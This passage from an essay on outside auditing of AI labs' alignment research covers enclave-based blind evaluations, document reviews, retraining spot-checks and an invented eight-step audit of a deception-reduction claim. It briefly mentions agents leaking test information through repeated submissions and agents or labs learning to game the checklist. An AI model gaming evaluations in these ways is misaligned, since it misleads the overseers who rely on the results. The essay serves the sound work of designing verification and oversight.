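Each of the economists' arrangements has an equivalent for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) the lab keeps secret:

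| Arrangement in economics | Equivalent for a closed model | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| The checker gets private access to the data | The auditor queries the model through an API | How the lab trained the model, and whether customers use the same version |
| A third party works in a secure facility | The auditor works at the lab, or both sides use a sealed computing environment | Any code she can't inspect, and any runs the lab withholds |
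| Someone checks only the documents | The auditor reads private reports and questions staff | Whether the code gives the reported numbers |

METR has done checks based on documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes another review, for which METR read five passages that the public couldn't see and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Most referees see less than this, but reviewing documents is no substitute for running an experiment.

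The secure facility suits closed weights best because the auditor can run tests while the weights stay under the lab's control. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a version of this that also kept the auditor's prompts secret from the lab. They used an enclave, which is a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the company running the machine should not be able to read it. Their method works as follows:

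1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special rights.
2. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side compares this with the software it expects.
3. The lab uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads the test prompts.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide sensitive parts, but a hidden part can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
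5. The code runs after both sides approve it, and the enclave releases only the agreed results.

In the main trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. Trask and colleagues describe how the test worked but report no scores, so the trial is evidence that the arrangement is feasible but not that the model is safe.

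The trial also fell short of the design. Google's model depended on proprietary functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or hold it to the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the report about what the enclave was running. Although the test was meant to keep the evaluator's prompts secret from Google, the evaluator still had to trust Google to some extent.

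The signed fingerprint covers the software and does not by itself show that the weights are the ones customers use. A lab could partly address this by publishing a fingerprint of the weights when it makes a claim. An enclave test of a finished model would still show only how the model behaves. To confirm that a particular training method caused the behaviour, an auditor would have to start new training runs inside the lab.

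### Hazardous material, withdrawn models and very large runs

Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as prompts that ask for help with biological weapons or a jailbreak that works on a deployed model. The AILuminate trial included prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs, so the arrangement still required people who could handle such material safely.

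The public could see the overall score, the scoring rules and a few harmless prompts in the same format as the secret ones. Readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment that the secret prompts were good tests. A second auditor with the same permission could read a random sample of them and publish her opinion of their quality.

Planning ahead makes it easier to check research on a model that its owner later withdraws. The American Economic Association's five-year rule could apply to model weights, with the lab keeping the exact version and running a checker's tests on request. The Alignment Journal's preference for claims that outlast any one model also helps, because a finding that holds on several open models can still be checked after a closed one is withdrawn. But that preference doesn't help with claims about how the withdrawn model behaved.

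It is unclear who would have the computers to repeat very large training runs. López-Moreno and colleagues mention the particle physics laboratory CERN, which runs two independent detectors so that one can replicate the other's experiments. The nearest equivalent would be one AI lab testing another's method, but competitors might refuse to share the details.

A cheaper option is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. Suppose a run took 10,000 GPU-hours and the lab saved the model 100 times at equal intervals. A checker could resume training from three of the saved versions and see whether each leads to the next, within a tolerance. This would take 300 GPU-hours, or $600 at $2 an hour. If ten of the 100 segments did not follow the described method, she would have a 27% chance of picking at least one of them. This check would not show whether a new run with another seed would give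 the same result.

### A procedure for one invented claim

Suppose that agents at a lab try 150 training methods on an open model and report that the best one cuts its deception score from 40% to 15%. The lab wants to announce the method and use it on a production model. An outside auditor could check the claim in eight steps:

1. **Register the claim.** Before the search starts, the lab records how it will measure deception and count refusals. Once it has a winner, it adds the exact claim and the smallest improvement that would count as success on new prompts, here eight percentage points.
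2. **Freeze the code and write-up.** The lab deposits both in an outside archive, with a fingerprint of the trained weights. Any later change creates a new version.
3. **Deposit all runs.** The auditor receives the code, scores, seeds and trajectories for all 150 attempts, although the lab may keep sensitive parts from the public.
4. **Rerun the evaluation.** A checking agent that has only the replication package tests the trained model again. The auditor has already set a tolerance of two points.
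5. **Retrain with fresh seeds.** The auditor chooses 16 new seeds after the freeze and trains a model with each.
6. **Test on undisclosed data.** She gives the original and retrained models 1,000 prompts that neither the lab nor its agents have seen.
7. **Publish a graded verdict.** She grades each part of the claim separately and lists what she could not test.
8. **Allow an appeal.** The lab can dispute the findings before someone who took no part in the check. The original verdict stays on record.

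Most of the steps have a precedent, but few are in use for alignment research by agents:

| Step | Status for agents' alignment research | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Only proposed | The American Economic Association requires registration of randomised trials |
| Freeze | Write-ups in use inside Anthropic, outside archive only proposed | Anthropic's August study |
| Deposit all runs | Only proposed | OpenAI gave METR agent transcripts after a security incident |
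| Rerun the evaluation | Only proposed as an outside check before release | In use at economics journals, tested with agents at STAI-X |
| Retrain | Only proposed as an outside check before release | Tested with checking agents on published machine learning papers |
| Undisclosed data | In use inside Anthropic, only proposed for outsiders | Tested by AVERI on a Google model |
| Graded verdict | Only proposed | In use at cascad |
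| Appeal | Only proposed for reruns | The Alignment Journal's board hears appeals about papers |

The precedent for depositing all runs is an investigation of agents' conduct rather than of a research result. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, one for each agent run, so an auditor can evidently receive records on that scale. In research, a complete set of runs would also expose selection like the case Trask and colleagues mention, in which an AI lab tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best scorer.

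In the invented case, the rerun gives a score of 15.4%, the 16 retrained models average 19% on the original prompts, and the undisclosed prompts show a smaller improvement. The auditor publishes this verdict:

| Part of the claim | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives the published score | 15.4% instead of 15% | Reproduced |
| The gain holds with new seeds | 40% falls to 19% | Holds, slightly smaller |
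| The gain holds on new prompts | 41% falls to 28% | Holds, about half the published size |
| The method beats the other 149 | Not tested | No verdict |
| The method makes models honest in general | Not tested | No verdict |

The method passes the registered minimum because it still lowers the score by 13 points on new prompts. With a single badge, readers would not learn that almost half the published gain had disappeared.

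The auditor's time would cost much more than the retraining, especially if she had to write the prompts. She could use the same prompts for several claims, but she should test each claim only once and release only rounded overall scores. The April agents showed how much a tester can leak by answering repeated submissions.

The verdict should also specify when it expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. The invented verdict concerns an open model, so using the method on the lab's production model would require a new evaluation of that model.

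### Objections to the procedure

Agents can produce methods faster than outsiders can check them, and waiting for a check could keep a useful safety fix from users. The best solution is to delay only the announcement and production use while the agents continue their search. The auditor would have a deadline, after which the lab could publish the result labeled as unchecked by outsiders. In an emergency, the lab could use the fix temporarily during the check. This solution is convincing for small experiments that train in half an hour, but weaker for week-long runs, where the auditor might have to settle for a partial check.

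A pass may also create false assurance, especially if many studies that passed share a hidden mistake, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. The procedure's only safeguard is to limit what a verdict covers, so it grades each part of the claim and names the parts that nobody tested. Some readers will still remember only that the method "passed". An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring any announcement that mentions the check to also quote the weakest grade.

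Labs have good reasons to fear leaks of weights, training methods and hazardous prompts. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and the enclave trial suggests that an evaluator can test a model without receiving its weights. But whatever a lab withholds reduces what readers can verify. METR's right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence is a good minimum, because it protects the secret while letting readers know that something is missing.

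Once labs know the steps, they and their agents may learn to satisfy the checklist without doing better research. López-Moreno and colleagues expect attempts to cheat their own badge system, including "verification mills" that sell false reports, and would investigate any team that had vouched for a paper later found not to reproduce. For agents, the stronger protection is to keep part of the test unpredictable by having the auditor choose the seeds and prompts after the freeze and change the prompts before the lab can train on them. To game such a test, a lab has to make its method work on seeds and prompts it has never seen, which is close to what it claimed. The lab could still exploit a flaw in how the auditor measures deception, so the auditor should sometimes change the measure too.
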